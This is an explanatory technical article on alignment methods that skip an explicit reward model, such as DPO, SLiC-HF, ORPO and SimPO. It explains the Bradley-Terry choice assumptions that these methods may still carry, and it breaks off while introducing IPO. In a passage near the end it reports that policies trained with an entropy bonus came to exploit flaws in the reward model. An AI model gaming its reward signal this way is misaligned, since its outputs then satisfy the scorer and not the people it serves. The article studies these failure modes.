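# Alignment methods without a reward model, and the model of human choice they may still assume

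## Learning from human comparisons, with and without a reward model

A language model that has only learned to predict text will continue a prompt plausibly but may not answer it well. Developers therefore train it further on human judgements, usually that one response is better than another. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fit a second network, the reward model, to the judgements, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Since 2023, direct methods have trained the language model on the judgements themselves, without a reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the best known, and roboticists use related methods to train controllers.

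Direct methods are often called "reward-free" or "reward-model-free". The label accurately describes the engineering, but researchers disagree about whether it fits the theory, because the derivation of DPO starts from a formula for how people choose between two options, and a method can drop the reward model while keeping that formula.

### Policies, comparisons and two-stage training

The policy, written $\pi$, is the model being trained. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. For a language model, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives this probability as the product of the probabilities of the successive tokens (words or pieces of words). In robotics, a state replaces the prompt and an action replaces the response. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$,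 is a fixed copy of the model from before this stage of training, usually made after the model has learned to imitate written demonstrations. A comparison is a data point consisting of a prompt, two responses and a record of which response a person preferred.

People find it easier to compare responses than to score them. In early trials for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) noticed that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. They also found that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks.

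Two-stage training first uses such data to fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a single score, and then uses the scores to train a policy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. The team fitted a 6-billion-parameter reward model to these comparisons, then trained the policy with reinforcement learning. The policy produced a response, the reward model scored it, and the training algorithm made responses that scored well more probable. Labellers preferred the output of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

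The second stage does not maximise the score alone. Its objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

that is, expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average, over the responses the policy actually produces, of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference policy would rarely give. The number $\beta$ sets the price of each unit of distance.

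The penalty is there mainly because a reward model learns from a limited range of text, typically responses that the reference policy wrote, and its scores are unreliable outside that range. Without the penalty, Ziegler and colleagues' policies came to produce incoherent text. The penalty also preserves some variety in the responses. Another remedy is to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes. On one of the Ziegler team's summarisation tasks, labellers preferred the policy trained with fresh comparisons 71% of the time when the alternative was a policy trained only on comparisons of the original model's output.

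### The Bradley-Terry model and what it assumes

A reward model produces scores, but the data contain only choices. A choice model connects the two: it is a formula for the probability that a person picks one option over another. Most work on language models uses the one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes each response's chance of being chosen proportional to the exponential of its score, $r$. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ then depends only on the gap $z$ between their scores:

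$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2).$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ is this model's link function, the increasing curve that turns a difference in score into a probability. A score gap of 1, for example, means a 73% chance that the person chooses the higher-scoring response. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

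Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded choices probable. Each comparison with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$ adds $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$ to the loss, which is large when the rejected response has the higher score. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. If every response to a prompt gained ten points, no predicted choice would change, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the scores for a prompt. DPO's derivation uses this freedom.

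The formula is simple because it assumes a lot about people. One assumption is that each response has a single score, regardless of who judges it or what it is compared with. If a response is more accurate than the alternative but harder to read, that score has to reflect both qualities. When some forty contractors contribute to one dataset, as they did for InstructGPT, the formula treats their differences of opinion as noise around a shared score. Two labellers who are both unsure can produce the same data as two who firmly disagree. The 72.6% agreement rate that Ouyang and colleagues report among their training labellers could reflect either case.

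Because scores are numbers, preferences cannot form a cycle. If most choices favour A over B and B over C, most must also favour A over C. The model also fixes how often A must beat C, so a dataset without cycles can still violate it. The logarithm of the odds that one option beats another equals the difference between their scores, as *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) sets out, and the A–B and B–C differences add up to the A–C difference. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time.

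Noise depends only on the score gap. A pair of short factual answers and a pair of long essays on different themes produce the same rate of "wrong" choices if their gaps are the same, even though the essays are much harder to compare. As the gap widens, the error rate falls towards zero. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that their raters answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the case, which caps the predicted probability at 95%.

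Random noise also does not account for systematic mistakes. A consistent habit of the labellers goes into the score, and the policy learns to satisfy that habit. This seems to have happened in Ziegler and colleagues' work on summarisation. Their policies mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and labellers preferred the results to summaries written by people, perhaps because some labellers used copying as a quick check for accuracy.

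The remaining assumption is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce made the basis of a theory of choice in 1959. It holds that the relative odds of choosing one option over another stay the same regardless of what other options are available. The standard counterexample comes from the economist Gérard Debreu, and *Debreu's choice model* restates it. Suppose a commuter who doesn't care about colour is equally likely to take a car or a blue bus, and then a red bus is added that is otherwise identical to the blue one. Luce's rule keeps the odds between the car and the blue bus even, so it predicts that the commuter will take each of the three vehicles a third of the time. But such a commuter would still take the car half the time.

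Nobody can observe such a failure in pairs alone, because there is never a third option. In paired data, the axiom appears only as the adding-up rule for score gaps. The axiom matters more when people choose from longer lists. Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers for the best of four continuations and fitted the many-option version of the same formula. If three of the four were near-copies, that formula would predict the wrong split of votes.

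L. L. Thurstone's older model, from 1927, assumes that the impression each option makes varies according to a normal distribution. The probability of choosing one option over another therefore depends on the gap between their scores through the normal cumulative distribution function instead of the logistic function. In its simplest form, where the variations are independent and equally large, the model still gives each option a single score, rules out cyclic preferences, and predicts nearly the same choices between pairs as the logistic model. However, it does not obey Luce's axiom when there are more than two options.

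### Three meanings of "reward-model-free"

Writers can use the phrase "without a reward model" to make three claims of very different strength, and arguments about direct methods go wrong when people confuse them.

In its weakest and most common sense, "reward-free" means that a method doesn't train a separate reward network. *RoDiF* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning robot policies, uses the term for methods that learn a policy from preferences without explicitly learning a reward model, and counts DPO among them. Anyone can check whether a method is reward-free in this sense by listing the networks in the training run.

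A stronger claim is that no scalar reward appears anywhere in the derivation. DPO does not meet this standard. Its derivation supposes a hidden score behind people's choices, and its loss treats a quantity computed from the policy, the implicit reward, as that score. Nathan Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, calls this a common misunderstanding and describes DPO as "learning a reward model at its core". The absence of the letter $r$ from a formula proves little. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the probability that a person prefers one trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) to another using only the policy's own likelihoods:

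$$P(\tau^{+}\succ\tau^{-})=\frac{\pi(\tau^{+})^{\alpha}}{\pi(\tau^{+})^{\alpha}+\pi(\tau^{-})^{\alpha}}=\sigma\big(\alpha\log\pi(\tau^{+})-\alpha\log\pi(\tau^{-})\big).$$

The right-hand side, a rearrangement of the left, is the Bradley-Terry model again, with $\alpha\log\pi(\tau)$ as the score.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) that the method, like its predecessors, "relies on a theoretical preference model", such as Bradley-Terry. They did not make the strongest claim about DPO, that it assumes nothing about how people choose. It is harder to tell whether the algorithm itself needs such a model or only the published derivation does.

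A method can satisfy one of these claims and fail another. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes work from 2012 that trained a classifier for each pair of possible actions to predict which one an expert would favour in a given state, then combined the predictions by vote. This method has a separately trained preference model but no scalar reward. Other early work fitted a scalar score by requiring only that the preferred trajectory score higher by a margin, without specifying a probability of choice. Removing the reward network therefore does not by itself determine whether a method uses a scalar score or assumes a model of choice.

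### From early preference-based learning to DPO

Direct methods are older than language model alignment. In the early 2010s, researchers in preference-based reinforcement learning wanted to train agents on tasks where numerical rewards are awkward to specify. Medical treatment planning was a common example, because it is hard to assign a number to a patient's death. Wirth and colleagues sort the resulting algorithms by whether they use the comparisons to learn a policy, a model of which option the expert prefers, or a utility function that scores behaviour.

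Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli described an early method for learning a policy from comparisons in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012). They showed an expert two short runs from the same starting state and asked which was better. They assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and tends to prefer the run closer to what this policy would have done, with normally distributed noise. From the answers, they computed which policies were probable targets and selected the best candidate. They trained no reward network, but they did assume a Thurstone-type choice model in which distance from the target serves as the score. Their experiments could not test that assumption, because the "expert" was a program that produced its answers from the same model.

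In 2014 Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues went much further in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, with an algorithm that needs no score for behaviour and no formula for noise. It keeps a population of candidate policies, runs them, and asks for comparisons between the runs. One policy beats another if its runs win more often than they lose. The algorithm ranks each candidate by how many others it beats, then generates the next population from the highest-ranked. It also allows cycles between policies, which can arise even when the judgements of individual runs are perfectly consistent, just as three dice can be numbered so that each usually beats the next and the last usually beats the first. Busa-Fekete and colleagues also proved that, under mild continuity conditions, there is always some random mixture of policies that no rival beats more than half the time. The method comes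 close to satisfying all three claims, but it still assumes that the more frequent winner is the better policy, and when the expert cannot rank two runs, it gives each half a win.

This independence required more human judgements. Wirth and colleagues point out that the ranking approach cannot reuse old comparisons, since each new pair of policies needs new ones, whereas a fitted utility function can score new behaviour without further human input. Christiano and colleagues fitted a utility function when they scaled learning from comparisons up to deep networks in 2017. People compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, typically taking three to five seconds to answer. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. The choice model was Bradley-Terry, with each clip scored by the sum of its rewards (later work proposed regret, a measure of how far behaviour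 falls short of the best available, as a better account of what people judge). Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019, and InstructGPT made it standard.

By then the drawbacks of two-stage training were clear. It needs several large networks at once and has to generate text throughout the second stage, and Rafailov and colleagues described it as complex and often unstable. In January 2023 An, Zuo and colleagues returned to the direct approach for control tasks in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*. Their method scored whole policies by how well each agreed with the recorded preferences, and with real human labels it matched or beat methods that fit a reward model first. For language models, Lambert credits Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC-HF) as the first modern direct method, but it did not catch on. DPO, released in May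 2023, became widely used, and Meta's Llama 3 Instruct was among the models trained with it or a variant. DPO kept the objective of two-stage training and the Bradley-Terry formula, but took the score from the policy's own probabilities.

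## How DPO replaces the reward model with the policy itself

Two-stage training fits a reward to human choices and then searches for the policy that does best under that reward. The search takes a lot of computation, but in theory an exact formula gives the best policy. Inverting the formula gives, for any policy, a reward under which that policy is optimal. DPO therefore needs no separate reward model. It adjusts the policy until the reward calculated from it fits the recorded choices.

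Rafailov and colleagues solve the penalised objective of two-stage training for the policy, rearrange the solution into a formula for the reward, and substitute that formula into the Bradley-Terry model. Only the last step involves an assumption about people.

### The best policy for a given reward

Take one prompt $x$ and any reward $r$. Two-stage training maximises expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. Dividing by $\beta$ and reversing the sign gives an equivalent quantity to minimise:

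$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right].$$

Now multiply each response's reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so that responses with a high reward gain weight. These weights need not add up to 1. Their total is the normalising term, also called the partition function, and dividing by it turns the weights back into a probability distribution:

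$$Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad \pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The quantity to minimise can be written as $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})-\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi=\pi^{*}$, so $\pi^{*}$ is the optimal policy.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and $\beta$ is 1.

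| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Weight | Optimal probability | Log of optimal over reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.33 | −0.42 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.13 | −0.42 |

The weights add up to $Z = 1.515$. The probability of B, the only response with a positive reward, rises from 0.3 to 0.54. The probabilities of A and C shrink in the same proportion, so A stays two and a half times as probable as C. When responses have equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps their relative probabilities from the reference policy.

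Rafailov and colleagues took this solution from earlier work on reinforcement learning. It holds for any reward, whether it comes from people or a program. It is hard to use directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible responses of twenty tokens.

### Reading a reward off a policy

Taking logarithms of the optimal policy and solving for the reward gives

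$$r(x,y)=\beta\big[\log\pi^{*}(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, written $\hat r(x,y)$. It is positive for responses that are more probable under the policy than under the reference policy, and negative for those that are less probable. The second term is the same for every response to the prompt. In the example, the implicit rewards are −0.42, 0.58 and −0.42. Each is lower than the original reward by 0.42, the logarithm of $Z$, but B's is still exactly 1 higher than the others. With $\beta$ at 0.5 instead, B's optimal probability would be 0.76 and its log-ratio would be 2 higher than the others. Multiplying that difference by $\beta$ would again give 1.

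Losing the constant does no harm. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, so that $r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+f(x)$. Adding ten points to all three rewards in the example multiplies every weight and $Z$ by the same factor, so the optimal probabilities stay at 0.33, 0.54 and 0.13. The shift does not change comparisons either, so the part of the reward that comparisons leave undetermined is exactly the part that does not affect the optimal policy.

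The team also proved that the implicit reward can represent any reward, up to equivalence. If $\beta$ is positive and the reference policy gives every response some probability, each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the one for which $Z(x)$ equals 1. The proof lets $\pi$ be any distribution, but a real network can represent only some distributions, and the implicit reward can be wrong when the network can't represent the one it needs.

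Multiplying the reward by a constant changes the policy, unlike adding a constant. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. The reward therefore needs a fixed scale, which in DPO comes from the choice model.

### Where the model of human choice enters

Up to this point, nothing connects the reward to anything a labeller does. DPO makes the connection by assuming that labellers choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, with some unknown true reward behind their choices. Substituting the formula for the reward into that model gives

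$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\big[\hat r(x,y_1)+\beta\log Z(x)\big]-\big[\hat r(x,y_2)+\beta\log Z(x)\big]\Big).$$

The two copies of $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancel, and the impossible sum disappears. The probability of a human choice now depends on four numbers that language models can easily supply: the probability of each response under the policy and under the reference policy. All that remains is to choose the policy, $\pi_\theta$, that makes the recorded choices most probable, just as two-stage training chooses its reward model:

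$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

This is the loss that two-stage training uses for the reward model, except that the implicit reward replaces the network's score. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) therefore describes DPO as optimising the reward model and the policy at the same time.

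The Bradley-Terry model contributes two things here. For the cancellation, it is enough that choices depend on the difference between two scores. The logistic curve then determines how large a difference corresponds to a given share of votes. If a fraction $p$ of labellers prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, the fitted gap is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the optimal policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^{*}(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\times\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

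In the example, the reference policy gives B and A odds of 0.6 to 1. A reward gap of 1 corresponds to 73% of votes for B, or odds of 2.7 to 1. Multiplying 0.6 by 2.7 gives optimal odds of about 1.6 to 1. If B had won 95% of the votes, the multiplier would have been 19 instead of 2.7. DPO thus uses the size of a majority to measure how much better the winner is. If the vote is unanimous, the multiplier is infinite whatever the value of $\beta$, a problem that led to Identity Preference Optimization (IPO).

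The same substitution works for rankings of more than two responses. The Plackett-Luce model, a generalisation of Bradley-Terry, treats a ranking as a series of choices: the person picks the best of all $K$ responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Each pick has a probability proportional to the exponential of the reward. With implicit rewards as the scores, the probability of the ranking $y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_K$ is

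$$\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_j)}}.$$

The normalising term cancels in every factor because it appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator. This version could use a whole ranking, such as those InstructGPT's contractors produced, without first splitting it into pairs. It also relies more on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, because it assumes at each pick after the first that the responses already removed do not affect the odds between the rest. Lambert notes that practitioners use it far less than the pairwise version.

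By this argument, DPO and two-stage training share an optimum, given enough data and a flexible enough policy, but they may behave differently before reaching it. Two-stage training measures the KL penalty on responses that the policy generates during training. DPO's loss has no separate penalty and uses only the responses in the dataset. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, found that the restraint such losses impose generally differs from the KL divergence in the original objective.

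### What a training step does

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the second bracket pushes the preferred response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down. The factor in front sets the size of the push and equals the probability that the current implicit reward assigns to the wrong choice. At the start, the policy and the reference policy are the same, so every implicit reward is zero and every comparison has a weight of one half. Once the preferred response's implicit reward leads by 1, the weight falls to 0.27, and at a lead of 3 it is below 0.05. If the preferred response trails by 1, the weight is 0.73. Training therefore concentrates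 on the comparisons that the policy still gets wrong. Some of these may be labelling errors, which the loss treats the same way as hard cases. Christiano and colleagues' choice model assumes that 10% of answers are random, but the DPO loss includes no such assumption.

The weighting matters in practice. As a baseline, Rafailov and colleagues tried unlikelihood training, which raises the preferred response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's without the weight. The resulting model summarized Reddit posts largely by repeating the word "when" dozens of times. Training can keep lowering a text's log-probability without limit, and DPO's weight makes the updates smaller as the gap between the two responses grows.

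The loss depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards, so it can fall while both responses become less probable, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor. Lambert calls this one of DPO's core issues and notes that the lost probability may go to text that appears nowhere in the data.

Each training step computes the policy's log-probabilities for the two stored responses and compares them with the reference policy's, without generating new text. The reference policy never changes, so developers can compute its log-probabilities once and store them, which, according to Lambert, halves peak memory use. When the model that wrote the responses is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend making a reference policy by fine-tuning on the preferred responses, so that the data are at least typical of its output.

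### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks with models of up to six billion parameters. They compared it mainly with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for the second stage of two-stage training.

In the first task, GPT-2-large had to continue the first few tokens of a film review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the team could measure exactly how well each method optimised it. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier's scores to produce six comparisons per opening. Across 22 training runs with different methods and penalty strengths, they repeatedly recorded the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference policy. DPO earned the highest reward at every level of divergence, even compared with versions of PPO that used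 the classifier's own scores instead of a reward model's estimates.

That is good evidence that DPO optimises the shared objective efficiently, at least on a small problem. But it isn't evidence about how humans choose, because the comparisons always favoured the higher-scoring text, without the noise that the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

For the second task, the team trained GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, to summarise Reddit posts, using human comparisons from an earlier summarisation project. GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones. With sampling randomness turned off, DPO's summaries won 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. DPO's win rate also dropped less when the team increased the randomness, while PPO's could fall to the level of the base model. On news articles, which neither policy had seen in training, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO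 26%.

People who compared the two methods' Reddit summaries preferred DPO's 58% of the time. On the same comparison, GPT-4 preferred DPO's 47% of the time when told to judge only which summary better covered the important points, and 54% when told to consider concision too. The team used the concision prompt for its main results because its win rates were closer to the human ones. The human preference for DPO is therefore real but modest, since its 8-point lead over an even split is similar to the 7-point shift in GPT-4's result when the prompt changed.

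The third task, dialogue, used 170,000 conversations from Anthropic, each ending in two responses, one marked as preferred by a human. The team fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the preferred responses, applied DPO, and then had GPT-4 compare the results with the preferred responses in the test set. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on those responses. It did about as well as sampling 128 responses and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. The team could find no setting in which a publicly available PPO model beat the base Pythia model, so they used the best of 128 samples as a rough proxy for PPO.

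The dialogue result has been the hardest to repeat. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, could not reproduce the DPO baselines on Anthropic's data with the official code. In another library's implementation, DPO did no better than the supervised model it started from, and results varied widely between runs. They tried this only as part of another study, so the cause could lie in the settings, but the failure is a reason to give the dialogue result less weight than the summarisation one.

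### Relatives that drop the reference policy

DPO needs the reference policy's probabilities for every comparison. SLiC-HF, ORPO and SimPO leave the reference policy out of the loss, and in doing so each drops a different part of DPO's derivation.

SLiC-HF appeared in the same month as DPO and owes nothing to the derivation. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, adapted an existing method that trained a model to give higher probability to text resembling a reference answer. They replaced resemblance with human preference. The loss is

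$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC-HF}}=\max\big(0,\;\delta-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{target}}\mid x).$$

The first term is a hinge loss. With $\delta$ set to 1, as in the experiments, a comparison adds nothing to it once the preferred response is at least $e\approx 2.7$ times as probable as the rejected one. The second term is ordinary supervised training on some good response, weighted by $\lambda$. Like the KL penalty, it keeps the policy close to the supervised model.

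The loss contains no Bradley-Terry term. A hinge assigns no probability to a choice, and it also ignores the size of the majority. The gap that minimises the expected hinge loss for a pair is the full margin $\delta$ whether 55% or 95% of labellers prefer the same response.

Tang and colleagues restore the reference policy to SLiC by writing its loss as a hinge on the same difference in log-ratios that DPO uses, leaving out the supervised term. This version follows DPO's derivation up to the formula for the reward and departs from it only at the step where DPO introduces the choice model. *Cal-DPO* (2024) suggests that the hinge may have an advantage because it does not require preferences to follow the Bradley-Terry model. The hinge version still relies on a scalar score, however, and Tang and colleagues point out that maximising a reward already assumes that all responses can be ranked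 from best to worst in a single order.

Only one version of SLiC-HF is a direct method, because it trains on the human comparisons themselves. For the other versions, Zhao and colleagues first trained a separate model on the comparisons, then used it to rank new samples from the policy. One model scored summaries individually. Another compared two summaries and picked the better one, and it agreed with held-out human labels slightly more often (73.2% versus 71.3%).

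The team evaluated a 770-million-parameter model on Reddit summaries, using the pairwise ranking model as the judge. The supervised model beat the human-written summaries 45% of the time, the direct version 83%, and the version trained on freshly ranked samples 86%. The direct version's summaries kept getting longer during training, and the team used the ranking model to choose a checkpoint, so even this run depended on a trained preference model, though not to compute its gradient. Human raters preferred the best SLiC-HF model to a much larger PPO model 66% of the time, but SLiC-HF's summaries were longer, and the two were about equal after controlling for length.

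ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimisation, began with a flaw in supervised fine-tuning. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, trained a small model on nothing but the preferred responses in Anthropic's dialogue data and saw the probability of the rejected responses rise as well. Good and bad answers to a question share most of their vocabulary and style, and supervised training contains no penalty for the bad ones. Hong and colleagues added one:

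$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=-\log P_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right),\qquad \text{odds}_\theta=\frac{P_\theta}{1-P_\theta}.$$

Here $P_\theta$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, which makes long and short responses comparable. If $P_\theta$ is 0.5 for the preferred response and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, and the logistic term equals 0.6. A single training run optimises both the supervised term and the penalty, with no separate supervised stage. *RainbowPO* (2024) treats the supervised term as ORPO's form of regularisation.

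ORPO has no penalised objective, no optimal policy to invert and no normalising term to cancel, so none of the steps in DPO's derivation apply to it. Yet the second term of its loss has exactly the Bradley-Terry form, with the log-odds as the score. Hong and colleagues justify that term as a mild penalty on an unwanted style, which doesn't require assuming that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and they don't claim that people do. Even if people did, the supervised term would pull the policy away from the values that best fit their choices.

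Hong and colleagues reported better scores than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own. Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, scored 6.4% with ORPO and 0.8% with supervised training followed by DPO. But when Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) tuned each method separately in *SimPO*, DPO scored higher than both ORPO and SLiC-HF on the length-controlled version of the benchmark in all four set-ups.

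SimPO, the method that Meng and colleagues were proposing, stays much closer to DPO. They objected that DPO trains one quantity and uses another. The implicit reward compares the policy with the reference policy, but at the time of use the policy generates text alone. In the three-response example, suppose C's reward were 0.5. C would then have a higher implicit reward than A, but its optimal probability would be 0.20 against A's 0.30, because the reference policy favoured A from the start. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, the preferred response had the lower average log-probability in almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ordered correctly. SimPO therefore uses the average log-probability itself as the score:

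$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response and $\gamma$ is a margin by which the preferred response should win.

Çağatan and Akgün later showed which step of DPO's derivation this changes. Replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, that is, for spreading probability over many responses. The optimal policy is then proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, with no reference probability in front. Inverting it gives $r=\beta\log\pi^{*}+\beta\log Z$, and the normalising term cancels in the Bradley-Terry model exactly as before. In the example, the optimum under an entropy bonus would be 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. A and C become equally probable, because nothing remains of the reference policy's preference for A. (A different change to the same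 step is f-DPO, which, as *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it, keeps the reference policy and the logistic loss but swaps the KL divergence for another measure of distance.)

The division by length and the margin do not follow from this derivation, and Çağatan and Akgün describe both as empirical additions. When Meng and colleagues trained one of their models without the division by length, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and it began to produce long, repetitive text. Removing the margin instead lowered the win rate to 16.8%.

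With the margin, the Bradley-Terry term keeps its form but is no longer, strictly speaking, a probability of choice. Meng and colleagues compare the margin to home advantage, a standard extension of the model for sports. But a home team has its advantage before the match starts, whereas SimPO subtracts $\gamma$ from whichever response won. With $\gamma$ at 1 and two equally good responses, the formula gives each a 27% chance of winning, so the two chances add up to 54% instead of 100%.

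SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 percentage points on the length-controlled benchmark across the four set-ups, and it cut training time by about a fifth. The benchmark gains reflect agreement with automated judges. Two of the set-ups used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI model rated the responses. In the other two, a small ranking model picked the best and worst of five samples. The logistic term was therefore not modelling a person's choice in any of the four set-ups.

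Leaving out the reference policy does more harm in some settings than in others. Çağatan and Akgün tried the entropy bonus in two-stage training, where the policy writes new responses as it learns. At the learning rate that works well with a KL penalty, models of all three sizes they tested came to exploit flaws in the reward model. They suggest that SimPO avoids this because it trains on a fixed dataset and has a target margin. SimPO's loss can still fall while the preferred response becomes less probable. *SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) addresses that problem with a loss that combines a SLiC-style hinge, a supervised term for the preferred response, and a penalty for making the rejected response's tokens too improbable.

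It is unclear how much the choice among these losses matters. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems with DPO and 19 variants, including ORPO, SimPO and a hinge loss, with five runs of each. After correction for multiple comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 percentage points. With a seven-billion-parameter model, SimPO scored highest, at 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%, though Li did not measure how much those scores vary between runs. The training pairs came from the model's own attempts at the problems, so the study compares the losses as optimisation methods and does not test how well each would fit human judgements.

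## Optimising the chance of winning instead of a score

DPO uses the logistic curve to convert the size of a majority into a difference in score, so a unanimous vote becomes an infinite difference. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proposed skipping the conversion and training the policy to maximise the probability that people prefer its responses. This method, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), does not assume the Bradley-Terry model, but it measures success against a fixed set of opposing responses. When preferences form a cycle, which response looks best depends on the opponents chosen. Later methods let the opponent change along with the policy, which turns training into a game.

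### The general objective and IPO

For a given prompt, let $p(y\succ y')$ be the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$. Let $\mu$ be the distribution that supplies the opposing responses, normally the policy that wrote the dataset. Azar and colleagues maximise

$$\max_{\pi}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y')\big)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

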